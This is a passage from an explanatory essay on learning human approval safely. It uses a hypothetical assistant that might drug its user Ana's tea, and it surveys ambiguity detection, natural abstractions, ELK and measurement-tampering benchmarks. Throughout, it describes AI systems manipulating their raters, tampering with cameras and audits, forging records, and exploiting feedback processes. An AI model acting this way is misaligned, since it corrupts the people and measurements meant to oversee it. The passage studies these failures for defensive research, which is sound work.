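This works only if the networks differ in the relevant way. Suppose each network adopts one of the four readings at random, with the invented learner's starting probabilities. Five networks would then all accept the drugged yes about 88 per cent of the time, leaving no disagreement to notice. It would take nearly 120 networks to reduce the chance of this to below 5 per cent. Real networks built to the same design may be more alike than independent draws. In the experiment with strings of brackets, no one-layer model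 learned the nesting rule, so even a thousand of them would have included none that followed it. Engineers can instead train the networks to disagree, as DivDis does, if they have unlabelled cases on which the rival rules give different answers.

Taylor and colleagues discuss two other approaches. A Bayesian classifier could have a variable for how much the light matters in classifying a tank. Its training photographs wouldn't determine the value of that variable, so the classifier would become unsure about exactly the photographs that depend on it. It is hard to give the classifier the right variables. *Conformal prediction* gives each case a set of possible labels that contains the right one about 95 per cent of the time. An ambiguous case gets more than one label. But the guarantee requires the cases to come in random order, and they don't if the first case involving a drug comes after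 10,000 sober ratings. One error in twenty is also too many when a single error could be serious.

### Lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) derives a warning that a case is ambiguous from the kind of setting the designer had in mind when she wrote the reward. It treats the stated reward as evidence about what she wants only in settings of that kind.

A designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, but she doesn't think of lava. The reward for a path is w·φ, where φ lists the path's features, such as how much grass it crosses, and w lists their weights. The robot knows Alice's stated weights, but considers other weights she might really want. It assumes she was likely to state a reward that would lead to good behaviour in the training world. The probability of her stated reward, given true weights w, is proportional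 to exp(βw·φ̃), where φ̃ is the average of the features that the stated reward produces in training and β measures how good a designer she is.

No training path crosses lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever reward Alice states. Changing the lava weight in w therefore doesn't change the probability of her stated reward, so that reward gives no evidence about the weight, even if it includes a number for lava.

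A robot that knows this may still cross the lava. Suppose a shortcut crosses one square of lava but is otherwise worth 2 points more than the way round, and that lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 are equally likely. On average the shortcut gains 2 points, so a robot that maximises the average takes it. In the worst case the shortcut loses 8 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the path with the best worst case, so it goes round.

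They tested this on maps made of small squares. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of each test map was lava. In the easier tests, the robot had a feature for lava. In the harder ones, it received only 50 numbers for each square, whose distribution depended on the terrain, and Alice's reward came from examples of dirt, grass and the target, with none of lava. The robot still avoided lava far better than one that took her reward literally.

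Another test resembles Ana's case more closely. In training, two sensors always gave matching readings of the terrain, but in the test, one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The literal robot could head for the lava, while the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified. Ana's ratings come from a kitchen without drugs, just as Alice's reward comes from a map without lava. For Ana's assistant, the cautious approach amounts to scoring each action by the lower of S and J, the two features into which her approval split.

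### Alterations that raise no flag

All these methods can miss an ambiguous case if the correct rule is not among those they compare. Suppose the engineers forget the reflective reading and start the KWIK learner with the other three. After a "no" for the tea, only the earlier-self reading remains, and the learner never outputs "I don't know" again. It rejects Ana's gladness about the antidepressant without asking, and since it receives labels only when it asks, it never gets the one that would correct it. Inverse reward design has the same weakness, because the robot can't account for a true reward that its prior leaves out.

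Researchers have developed a form of KWIK that doesn't assume the correct rule is on the list, but according to Taylor and colleagues, the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of features, even for simple linear rules. For approval, the correct rule may well be missing from any list short enough to go through, because people's verdicts on altered approval fit none of the simple rules they usually offer.

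A network can also lack the feature that would reveal the difference. Li, Lu and colleagues trained one on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to try to detect pictures of dogs as unfamiliar. Given one familiar picture and one of a dog, a standard method based on distance ranked the dog as less familiar 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The network's training hadn't required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for them overlapped. In larger experiments, even a simple classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar pictures couldn't cleanly separate the hardest sets using the networks' features. Ana's learned formula could fail to detect the drug for the same reason.

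Sometimes the relevant information is lost before the comparison starts. If the assistant's plan reads "make tea, adding 2 ml from the blue bottle", it will be acceptable under all four readings, because the description omits what the bottle contains. Something similar happened in one version of the lava experiments, where a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target, and the robot reasoned about those labels. All the methods did much worse, partly because the program was fairly likely to label at least one square of lava as the target.

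An alteration can also happen in steps that each look familiar. Suppose the assistant flags any dose more than 1 mg above one it has given before. If it starts at zero and adds 1 mg a day, it reaches 100 mg on the hundredth day without a flag. If it instead compared each dose with the original ratings, which people gave with no drug, it would flag the dose on the second day. This comparison is harder for flattery or lost sleep, because nobody can say what counts as one unit of either.

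Taylor and colleagues describe a related problem in which an AI unplugs its camera and connects itself to a simulation where everything it observes looks like success. They suggest that such a system may have to judge its situation by the events that led up to it, as well as by what it expects to observe next. Ana's kitchen could look much the same after the drug as after a good day, and the AI would be able to tell the two apart only by what had happened earlier.

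### Flags on everything

A detector can avoid all these misses by flagging anything unfamiliar, but then nobody could use it. If the KWIK learner starts with every possible way of sorting the 1,048,576 actions, the surviving rules split evenly on each action Ana hasn't rated. So it asks her about all 1,038,576 of them, which prevents mistakes but means it never predicts a rating she hasn't already given.

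Even with the possible rules restricted, a learner may have to ask many questions. Suppose Ana approves an action exactly when certain of the twenty features are all present. A learner that may guess will find the rule after at most 21 mistakes. According to Li, Littman and Walsh's analysis, one that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" on the order of a thousand times. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (2010) studies learners between these extremes, which may make some mistakes so that they can ask less often. That seems reasonable for coffee but is a poor choice for the tea, because a mistake there would alter the person who is supposed to correct it.

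The order of the questions matters too. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares imagines a system that has learned from examples of people and spends its second week asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether the people need to have brains, the programmers have lost interest. Humans find it obvious which question matters more, but the system may not. *Reliable prediction* notes similarly that learners that choose their own questions can end up asking weird ones instead of informative ones.

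Caution can also make a robot miss good outcomes when nobody is available to answer its questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava, since Alice's reward covers neither. They therefore expected follow-up questions to the designer to be essential.

### What theory rules out

Some of these failures have no general solution. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that, without restrictions on the cases, an algorithm trained only on familiar ones can't learn to recognise unfamiliar ones. One obstacle is that a familiar case and an unfamiliar one can look identical. If the assistant's camera sees the same thing whether or not the tea contains a drug, a detector has to flag both or neither. The better choice depends on how common drugged tea will be, which can't be learned from sober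 ratings. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be impossible even when the two kinds of case never overlap, and conclude that one algorithm should not be expected to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that no detection algorithm works for every possible pair of distributions, even if familiar and unfamiliar cases never overlap and the algorithm can use any finite number of examples before stopping. This is because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries between the familiar and the unfamiliar.

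But they also found that detection is possible if every unfamiliar case lies at least some fixed distance from every familiar one. It is also possible if the two kinds of case don't overlap and one of the two distributions is smooth, so that cases don't suddenly become common or rare. They suggest that detectors may do well on standard tests because the test data have such properties. An electrode in Ana's brain is probably far from anything in her ratings, provided the description mentions it, but a drug dose that rises gradually from zero leaves no gap between familiar and unfamiliar cases.

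These theorems are about detecting novelty, so they don't rule out the KWIK learner that handled Ana's four readings. That learner succeeds without having to decide whether the tea is unfamiliar, because someone has given it a short list that contains the right answer. The theorems don't help with writing that list.

### Large models

Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Li, Lu and colleagues argue that detectors still measure the wrong quantity when they use larger models, more data or ensembles. Language models also misjudge their own abilities. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best models did so in more than one case in five, and proposes a training method to improve their accuracy.

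Progress looks better on small, well-defined tasks. *STAND* presents a method that learns rules from a few human instructions and estimates when its performance on unseen examples is improving. It did better than several standard methods, including version spaces (the sets of surviving rules that KWIK learners keep). But someone can test STAND's rules on the unseen examples, whereas checking whether a system has found every important ambiguity in Ana's ratings would require a list of those ambiguities.

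A language model has an advantage over the KWIK procedure because nobody has to write out its rival rules. If an engineer asked a current chatbot what Ana's ratings leave open, it would very likely mention drugs. But the engineer would be prompting it to look for ambiguity, whereas the assistant would have to notice the ambiguity unprompted, perhaps in the ten-thousandth plan of the day, with the blue bottle as its only clue.

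### Before Ana drinks the tea

Suppose the assistant flags the case as ambiguous only after Ana starts approving of everything. It asks her about the tea, she says yes, and the KWIK procedure deletes the earlier-self and reflective readings. The report and brain-state readings remain, and under both, any drug that produces real feelings of approval counts as approved. The learner will therefore never ask about such a drug again. Its deletions are permanent, whereas sober labels for the tea could still correct the invented Bayesian learner after a drugged yes misled it.

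The check therefore has to run on the plan, while Ana is sober. A monitor that compares her behaviour this week with last month's may catch a sudden run of yeses, though how reliably must be tested by experiment, and by then the drug has worked. A check on the plan has to rely on the assistant's prediction of what the drug will do to her. That prediction must include the change in how she judges things, because if it includes only that she will press yes, the four readings will not differ.

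Plans for getting an answer need the same check. Taylor and colleagues warn that a system whose goal is to do what a trusted human would have done might operate on that person's brain to find out what that is. An assistant rewarded for resolving ambiguities might likewise find it efficient to give Ana a drug that makes her more decisive before asking her.

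## Is approval a natural abstraction that excludes a drugged approver?

Concept extrapolation and ambiguity detection both need somebody to find the rival readings of approval and choose between them. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on formalizing abstraction (AXRP, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, 2022), has a theory that might make this unnecessary. He thinks the world is structured so that most capable learners will arrive at certain concepts. If approval is one of these concepts and drugged approval falls outside it, Ana's assistant could judge the tea correctly without seeing a label about drugs.

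His *natural abstraction hypothesis*, as quoted in LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, has two parts. The first is that for most systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself contains all the information that matters far away. The second is that a wide variety of learners will base their concepts on roughly the same summaries.

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) explains natural abstractions using the example of a tree. The exact position of a molecule in the tree has some effect on a person across the field, but the random motion of the air in between hides it. Only information that fits in a short description of the tree reaches the person. Similarly, a mouse running from a cat can ignore how each of the cat's hairs moves, but it needs to know where the cat is and which way the cat is going. Almost anything else the cat might chase would need the same information.

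### A hidden variable in the kitchen

*Natural Latents: The Math* turns the idea into a definition. A *latent* is a variable that nobody observes directly but that a model includes to explain what it does observe. Suppose the observations come in parts X₁, …, Xₙ. A latent Λ is *natural* over those parts if it satisfies two conditions, at least approximately:

- *Mediation*: for someone who knows Λ, the parts carry no further information about one another, so P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).
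- *Redundancy*: someone who ignores any one part can still recover Λ from the others.

The bias of a die is a natural latent over a long series of rolls, because the rolls are independent given the bias and leaving one out barely changes the estimate of the bias. Some systems have no natural latent. For example, two flips of a coin with an unknown bias are independent given the bias, but they are too few to estimate it accurately.

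Now take three parts from Ana's kitchen: what she says about an action, how her face looks, and whether she later lets the assistant do the same thing again. The obvious latent is "Ana judges it good". Suppose she judges half of all actions good, and each of the three signs matches her judgement 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Mediation then holds exactly, because when she judges an action good, her face looks pleased 99 per cent of the time, whatever she says. Redundancy holds approximately, because any two signs agree about 98 per cent of the time, and when they agree, they match her judgement in about 9,999 cases out of 10,000.

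But "Ana judges it good" can refer to either the approving state of her brain, B, or her undrugged judgement, J. B and J are practically always equal in her 10,000 ratings, so both are natural latents if either is.

Suppose the assistant drugs her on half the occasions when J is "no". The drug sets B to "yes" and lasts long enough that her words, face and conduct all follow B.

| With the drug in the data | Brain state B | Undrugged judgement J |
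|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pleased face when the variable is "no" | 1%, whatever she says | 50%, or 98% if she has said yes |
| Chance that the variable is "yes" when any two signs say yes | over 99.9% | 67% |

B still satisfies both conditions. J fails mediation because her words now give information about her face that J does not include, namely whether she is drugged. J fails redundancy because two signs of approval are no longer enough to infer what she would have thought. The natural latent over these three parts is therefore B, which counts drugged approval.

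The answer changes if the data also include several things Ana does after the drug wears off, such as rebooking the dinner and throwing out the tea. Those actions follow J, so B can't explain the connection between them, and J still can't explain the connection between her earlier words and face. The pair (B, J) satisfies both conditions, so the natural latent now contains both variables.

*Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023) identifies this dependence on the parts as one of the main gaps in Wentworth's theory. In its example, two particles are always on the same side of a line, so their positions share information. But a physicist could equally describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and these two quantities share no information. There is not yet a theory for choosing the right variables.

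The critique also notes that the mathematics defines the abstraction as all the redundant information together, without dividing it into separate concepts. A gear's temperature and speed of rotation are both redundant, but so is any weighted sum of the two, which nobody would call a natural concept. Similarly, the definition doesn't determine whether "approval" should refer to J alone, B alone or some mixture.

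### What translation guarantees

Natural latents matter mainly because of a theorem about translating concepts between minds. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses a stricter redundancy condition, in which each part alone is enough to recover the latent. Suppose the engineers and the AI make the same predictions about two observed parts, and the engineers and the AI each have a latent that makes those parts independent. If the engineers' latent is natural, it must be a function of the AI's latent, whatever else the AI's model contains.

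The proof is that the two parts are independent given the AI's latent, so that latent must contain any information the parts share. Either part alone determines the engineers' latent, so the AI's latent must contain it too. The redundancy condition is necessary for this guarantee because the AI might use either part as its latent, and the engineers can be sure of a translation only if their latent is recoverable from each.

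The theorem covers B and J equally well on Ana's sober ratings, because each is a function of the other there. It doesn't help with the tea, where B and J differ, because its guarantee covers only observations on which both models already agree.

### Four premises

The hopeful view of Ana's case needs four premises:

1. Capable learners converge on natural abstractions.
2. Approval is a natural abstraction.
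3. Its natural boundary leaves out approval produced by a drug.
4. Training on Ana's ratings attaches the learned concept to this abstraction and not to a nearby rule.

*Alignment By Default* supplies most of the argument, although it is about human values in general. Wentworth does not claim there that the concept of approval excludes drugged approval, so anyone applying his argument to the tea has to add the third premise.

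### Do learners converge?

Some everyday evidence supports the first premise. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, and Wentworth and Lorell infer that babies do nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. Neural networks trained only to predict often have a single unit, or a simple combination of units, that responds to trees.

Theory offers less support than it may seem to. According to the 2023 critique, no theorem had shown that training or natural selection would lead a learner to use natural abstractions. The existing results also don't account for how a mind stores information. If an AI encoded a concept in a way that was easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, no information would be lost in the information-theoretic sense, but engineers still couldn't read the concept. The critique also cites contrary experiments, including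 one in which networks with the same design and the same order of training data learned different representations of a small algebra task.

Most of the recent evidence comes from comparing large trained models. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) found that as vision models and language models grow, they increasingly represent the same things as similar. For example, if a language model represents descriptions of coffee and tea as similar, a vision model tends to represent pictures of them as similar. Huh and colleagues suggested that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

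Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size alone can inflate the similarity scores. Some common scores compare the overall pattern of relations among all the items tested. Even for two unrelated models, these scores rise with d/n, where d is how many numbers a model uses to represent each item and n is the number of items. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 24-layer models give 576 chances of a lucky match, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

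To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the items so that they no longer corresponded, measured the scores that arose by chance, and counted only similarity above that level. The apparent convergence in the overall pattern largely disappeared. Models still agreed significantly about which items were near neighbours, though not about how near. The chance level for neighbour agreement is low and doesn't depend on a model's width. For the 10 nearest neighbours among 1,000 items, it is 10/999, or about 1 per cent.

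The question is still open. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the overall convergence may have disappeared because of how the correction treats the best match over layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that still show convergence differ from those that no longer do in what they compare, as well as in whether they use near neighbours or the whole pattern. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus about what the models are converging on.

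Some convergence is therefore likely, but these studies don't test for it in the cases where Ana's engineers need it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* points out that measured agreement depends on the inputs as well as the models. Suppose one model represents approval as B and another as J, and a researcher finds that they agree perfectly on 1,000 of Ana's ordinary ratings. The researcher then adds 10 cases of drugged tea, which the first model places near the coffee orders and the second near the cancelled dinners. The models disagree about every drugged case, but their average agreement is still about 99 per cent as long as the ordinary cases mostly keep their neighbours.

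Ana's assistant has to predict what an action will do to her, but *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among models that predict the results of actions as largely unexplored. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to people, on the reasoning that if human brains share the common representation, larger and more broadly trained models should match brain activity more closely. But even a close match on ordinary sentences would not test the drugged cases.

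*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects the debate with a philosophical difficulty, the *disjunction problem*. Suppose part of a network becomes active whenever Ana approves, sober or drugged. The activity might represent approval, in which case it is wrong when she is drugged, or it might represent "sober or drugged approval", in which case it is always right. Finding the same activity in a second network doesn't show which of these it represents. The paper suggests looking at how the whole system uses a representation. For Ana, that would mean checking whether the assistant uses the activity to predict her next words or to decide whether an action was good for her.

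### Where approval ends

Wentworth argues in *Alignment By Default* that human values can be a natural abstraction even if they are messy, because a tree is just as messy inside and "tree" is still a natural abstraction. He is answering many people's first objection to the second premise, which is that human values are too messy to be natural because evolution assembled them from whatever happened to work. He thinks people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns, and gave about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would represent human values simply. He has since said he is more confident about the things people care about, such as trees or friends, than about values themselves.

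Approval may be a better candidate for a natural abstraction than values as a whole, since people have to predict one another's approval all day. But approval is a property of a person, not an object like a tree, and the theory has few worked examples of such properties. *A Test Suite for Concepts* more generally criticizes hand-waving about how the mathematics applies to various kinds of concept.

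The hopeful argument is weakest at the third premise. There is a good reason to draw a line at the drug. In the kitchen example, a sober Ana's yes carries nearly 1 bit of information about whether she would think well of the action, but it carries none if the drug makes her say yes to everything. A friend who wants to know whether the assistant is any good should ignore what she says while drugged, and so should a learner estimating the same thing. A learner could discover this difference without sharing human values.

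But her brain state is a natural category too. To predict what she will say in the next hour, the same friend needs to know B and can ignore J. A doctor choosing an antidote or a salesman deciding when to make his pitch would also want to know B. The words "burn" and "sunburn" differ in a similar way. A burn is a kind of skin damage, whatever caused it, while a sunburn has to come from the sun, even if a lamp could produce skin that looks exactly the same. Both concepts are useful, and using one doesn't make the other a mistake. The brain-state reading treats approval like a burn, defined by the state itself, while the readings that reject the drug treat it more like a sunburn, which also needs the right cause.

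So a good model of Ana would contain both variables. Naturalness could still help a great deal, because 2^1,038,576 rules fit her ratings and it could cut them to a short list. It would remove odd rules such as "grue", but probably none of the four readings of approval, and people disagree about many of the cases where those readings differ.

Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a deeper doubt in 2008. He called a concept an "unnatural category" if its boundary depends on what people value as well as on how things cluster in the world. Murder was one of his examples, because no description of Terri Schiavo's condition, however accurate, could settle whether ending her life support was murder.

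Wentworth's answer about messy trees doesn't fully meet this objection. A complicated concept can still have a boundary that doesn't depend on people's purposes, but Yudkowsky is concerned with concepts whose boundaries do. A forester and a painter can point to the same trees, while an election official and a friend asking about a film already mean different things by approval. If the engineers want the learner to exclude the drug because of what they value about Ana's judgement, the learner may not be able to work out that boundary even from a complete description of her brain and her tea.

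### Free will and manipulation

In 2026, Wentworth and Steven Byrnes argued about a closely related boundary, between advising people and manipulating them. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, starts from the way people picture free will, as if a person's wants had no causes. If a visitor lies to Ana about what a button does and she presses it, people attribute the press to the visitor's will and say he manipulated her. They also tend to call an influence advice if they like it and manipulation if they don't.

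But wants do have causes, such as ghrelin, a hormone released by an empty stomach, which Byrnes says can make him feel somewhat like a puppet. The better a model predicts someone, the more of these causes it includes, and the less sense it makes to ask whether a choice began with that person. He therefore expects increasingly capable AI to treat people much as an engineer treats any other system that responds predictably to what happens to it. The idea of manipulation would then stop guiding the AI's plans.

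An AI might keep the old picture alongside the new one, as people do. Byrnes says the moon seems to follow him at night, but he could still work at NASA and calculate lunar trajectories all day. The illusion does no harm because the calculations use a different model. He worries about manipulation for the same reason, since an AI could plan its dealings with people using an accurate model that doesn't include the concept.

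Byrnes looked for a definition that would survive in a better model and found none that solved his problem. One proposal compares what a person wants with what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but telling her a plain fact can also change what she wants. Another defines an agent as something whose ends are easier for an observer to predict than its means. By that definition, a person brainwashed into wanting paperclips would still be an agent if he pursued them cleverly. Under a third, the AI would inform people without aiming at what they end up wanting. Byrnes likes much about this one, but he doubts that an AI can explain anything new and difficult without aiming for the listener to understand it, and what people believe affects what they want.

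Byrnes's argument is about a blurred line, and the drugged tea is far from it. A model with no concept of free will could still represent the drug, the dose, and the fact that Ana's yes no longer depends on the action. But it might have no reason to treat the drug differently from other causes of her approval. The hunger hormone ghrelin also makes her approve of ordering dinner, and a good night's sleep makes her approve of more things. If every yes has causes in the body, the learner needs a standard for which causes disqualify it. Byrnes's argument makes it less likely that learning an accurate model would also provide that standard.

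Wentworth replied that a general problem-solver probably needs such a standard for its own use. It breaks a large problem into smaller ones and gives each to a part of itself. One part might reach its goal faster by overwriting another part's goal with its own. If this happened constantly, the system could never finish a complicated plan, so its parts must have some way of working together without hacking or manipulating one another. He guesses that there is one natural way to do this, and that humans may already use it without being able to describe it. He admits that the argument is "frustratingly non-constructive", because he gives a reason to think the concept exists but doesn't identify it.

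Byrnes doubts that minds have parts of this kind. Someone drying a wool sweater for an evening out may notice that a very hot dryer would be fastest, but he rejects the idea because the evening is still in the back of his mind. In the same way, a person studying one corner of a painting remains aware of the rest. Wentworth answered that people often do lose sight of the larger goal, focusing on the sweater and forgetting why they are drying it. Byrnes agreed, but said that people notice afterwards that they missed the real goal and learn from it. The only lesson he saw for AI was the familiar one that it should keep a supervisor's wishes in mind.

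One commenter thought Wentworth's point holds even for a mind that does one thing at a time. A person who needs to buy food might set a reminder on her phone, but she doesn't seriously consider making herself vomit so that she will be hungrier and buy more. Both would influence her later self, so something has to explain why she accepts only the first.

Even if Wentworth is right about problem-solvers, the concept may not transfer to Ana. An ordinary operating system provides a modest version of what he has in mind when it stops one program from overwriting another's memory. This works because engineers decided in advance which memory belongs to each program and which messages programs may exchange. Nobody has set such boundaries in Ana's brain. A rule that allowed influence through her eyes and ears but not through her blood would exclude the tea, but it would also exclude the antidepressant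 and allow a year of daily flattery.

Another commenter proposed asking which changes of mind people regard as legitimate. Many people avoid heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't trust how it would change them. This fits the tea example well. But the commenter expected legitimacy to be about as complex as human values, which is close to Yudkowsky's objection.

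### From the ratings to the concept

Suppose the first three premises are true, and a system trained to predict the world already has a simple internal representation of approval that excludes approval caused by drugs. Training on Ana's ratings still has to connect the learned concept to that representation. *Alignment By Default* describes how this could happen in two stages. A system first learns to predict a lot of unlabelled data. A second learner, with access to the first, then trains on human feedback. The second learner may adopt the existing representation because using it is an easy way to score well. Developers now train language models in roughly these two stages.

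The main danger, which the essay itself identifies, is that feedback always comes from some collection process, and a learner can do even better by modelling that process. Wentworth's hope depends on the data being good enough to point to human values but too noisy for the learner to work out how people produced the labels. He warns that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

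Ana's ratings show how it could close. Suppose she pressed the wrong button 200 times in 10,000, at random. No rule could predict those errors, so a learner that predicted her real judgement would achieve the best possible accuracy, 98 per cent. Suppose instead that she rated 400 actions before seven in the morning, half asleep, and pressed yes to all of them, although she would normally have rejected half. These 200 errors follow a pattern, so a learner that predicts the button gets all 10,000 labels right, while one that predicts her judgement still gets 200 wrong. The first learner has also learned that a yes counts even when her brain is in no state to judge, which brings it close to accepting the tea.

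Reward models tend to score longer answers higher, which suggests that models learn this kind of pattern in real training. More data and more capable learners could make the problem worse, because noticing when Ana is half asleep takes both. Armstrong thinks the intended meaning should rank just below the wireheaded one, but that would help only if the engineers could rule out the button first.

Wentworth gave the second stage a 10 to 20 per cent chance of producing an aligned AI if the first stage had produced a simple representation of human values. He gave the first stage 70 per cent, so the combined chance is 7 to 14 per cent, which matches his overall estimate of about 10. These were rough judgements from 2020 about whether an AI would pursue human values, not about how a learned concept would classify the drugged tea. He expected failures to come mainly from people trying one training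 objective after another and keeping the systems that seemed to do what they wanted. Engineers would be selecting in this way if they kept whichever of two assistants Ana preferred, and she would prefer one that had already drugged her tea.

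## Experiments on labels that can be tampered with

Nobody trains a model by drugging its raters, so experimental evidence about altered approvers has to come from analogous experiments. The closest ones tamper with a measurement, such as a camera image or an audit, and test whether a model can still identify what actually happened. Others train a model on ordinary judgements and then test it on unusual cases.

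### Two reporters

Much of this work goes back to a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. A part of it called the predictor works out what the camera will show if the AI takes a given series of actions, and people pick the actions whose predicted video looks good. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and feed the camera a picture of a diamond. The videos look the same in both cases, but the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it could not have predicted the fake picture.

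The researchers want to train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from what the predictor has computed. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. As long as nothing fools the raters, two very different reporters would have the same training error on those cases. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms and answers from that. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. If the raters sometimes make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower training error because it copies their mistakes, just as a learner that predicts Ana's button does better on the ratings she gave half asleep.

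For Ana, the question to the reporter would be "Does she approve of the cancelled dinner?" A human simulator predicts the yes she will give after the tea. A direct translator should report the truth, but the question is less clear than in the diamond example, where everyone agrees on what it means for the diamond to be in the vault. Even if a perfect translator reported that the tea contains a drug, that Ana's brain is in an approving state and that she would have objected at breakfast, her engineers would still have to decide which of these facts they meant by approval.

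A strategy in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* has the same limitation. It uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so trainers could reward reporters whose answers change with what really happened. Suppose Ana's engineers did this with two identical recordings of her pressing yes, one made while an electrode moved her finger. A reporter that uses the brain-state reading would answer differently in the two cases and earn the reward, but it would still accept approval produced by the tea.

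### Deceiving Ana and drugging her

A deceived person has false beliefs but the same values as before, and some theory now exists about how to learn from her. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but sometimes only hovered in front of it. People watching on video thought it had succeeded and rated it well. Given information about what the raters believed, the learner can credit their rating to grasping instead of hovering.

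In their model, a person's rating is found by multiplying how strongly she believes each feature is present by how much she likes it, then adding the results. Suppose there is one feature, which is +1 if Ana's dinner with her sister goes ahead and −1 if it doesn't, and Ana likes it with a weight of +1. The assistant cancels the dinner and shows her a fake calendar, so she believes the feature is +1 and her rating is +1 × +1 = +1. A learner that knows about her false belief divides the rating by the value she believes, +1, and recovers the right weight.

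Now the assistant drugs Ana's tea and truthfully tells her that the dinner is off. She believes the feature is −1 and still gives a rating of +1. The learner divides +1 by −1 and concludes that Ana dislikes having dinner with her sister. It modeled her beliefs perfectly but went wrong because the method treats what she likes as fixed, and the drug changed that. Even when the assistant only deceives the rater, Lang and Forré find that ratings can leave some ambiguity about her values. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs while rating cover enough of the possible combinations of features.

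Christiano and colleagues deliberately exclude alterations to people from the main problem, such as a virus that slowly changes someone's long-term values or tiny machines in the brain that could influence when neurons fire. They doubt that their methods could make an AI report such things. Instead they rely on manipulation being rare, since it usually requires a very carefully chosen action. They imagine a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote himself to making paperclips. Beforehand he would have been indifferent between this advertisement and many others, nearly all of which would have left him thinking a world of paperclips was pretty bad. So the AI should go by what he would conclude on average over the advertisements, which gives the one that converted him little effect.

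This works well for the tea. Suppose a thousand liquids could go into Ana's cup, all of which mean nothing to her, and only one would stop her minding about the dinner. The average then counts strongly against the assistant, but it also counts against the antidepressant. If she sees no difference between a thousand pills and only one would lift her depression, her gladness after taking that one barely affects the average.

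Christiano and colleagues noticed a similar difficulty with air. People might slowly go mad in most possible atmospheres, so sanity would be the exception. They suggest favouring the conditions people are adapted to by default, but applying that to Ana's brain chemistry would require a standard of healthy judgement, which people lack for the hard cases. They describe the whole approach as a best guess that needs much more work.

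### Tampering in four tasks

The first experiments used text and computer code. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four sets of examples, each with several measurements of whether something good had happened. When all the measurements indicate a good outcome, the example is a *real positive* if the outcome is good and a *fake positive* if it isn't.

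| Task | Measurements | Example of a fake positive | How the methods did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the diamond still in the vault after a short program runs? | Printed checks of shine, hardness and name | The program removes the diamond and rewrites the checks | Four methods clearly beat simple training |
| Will an AI in a story make its target profit? | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | The AI forges the website and the records | The best method beat simple training but was far from perfect |
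| Does a text meet a condition that triggers certain edits? | Whether the edited text has joy, predictions and a film reference | Other conditions trigger similar edits | Some methods did somewhat better than simple training |
| Is a computer function correct? | Whether it passes its tests | A function for adding two numbers doubles the first, and the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 | No method beat simple training |

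Each set has a *trusted* part, in which the measurements always match the outcome, and a wider *untrusted* part, in which some don't. For the diamond, a model trains on 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. About 2,000 of the untrusted programs are fake positives, but nothing marks them as fake. The score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

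Ana's sober ratings are like the trusted examples, and what she says, how she looks and what she does next are like the measurements. Her engineers plan to train on the trusted examples and hope that the right concept carries over. Roger and colleagues tried this on the profit stories. They first trained a model to predict the measurements, then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, on the trusted stories alone. The probe did worse than guessing. It scored well below 0.5, which means it usually ranked the forgeries above the real profits.

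The method that worked best on the stories used examples of failed tampering, in which the measurements disagree, such as when a thief swaps the diamond for a rock that is just as hard but doesn't shine. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to tell untrusted examples with disagreeing measurements from trusted ones, hoping that successful tampering would look like failed tampering inside the network even though its measurements all agree. The tasks about text edits and functions contain no strong traces of failed tampering, which may be why the methods did worse there.

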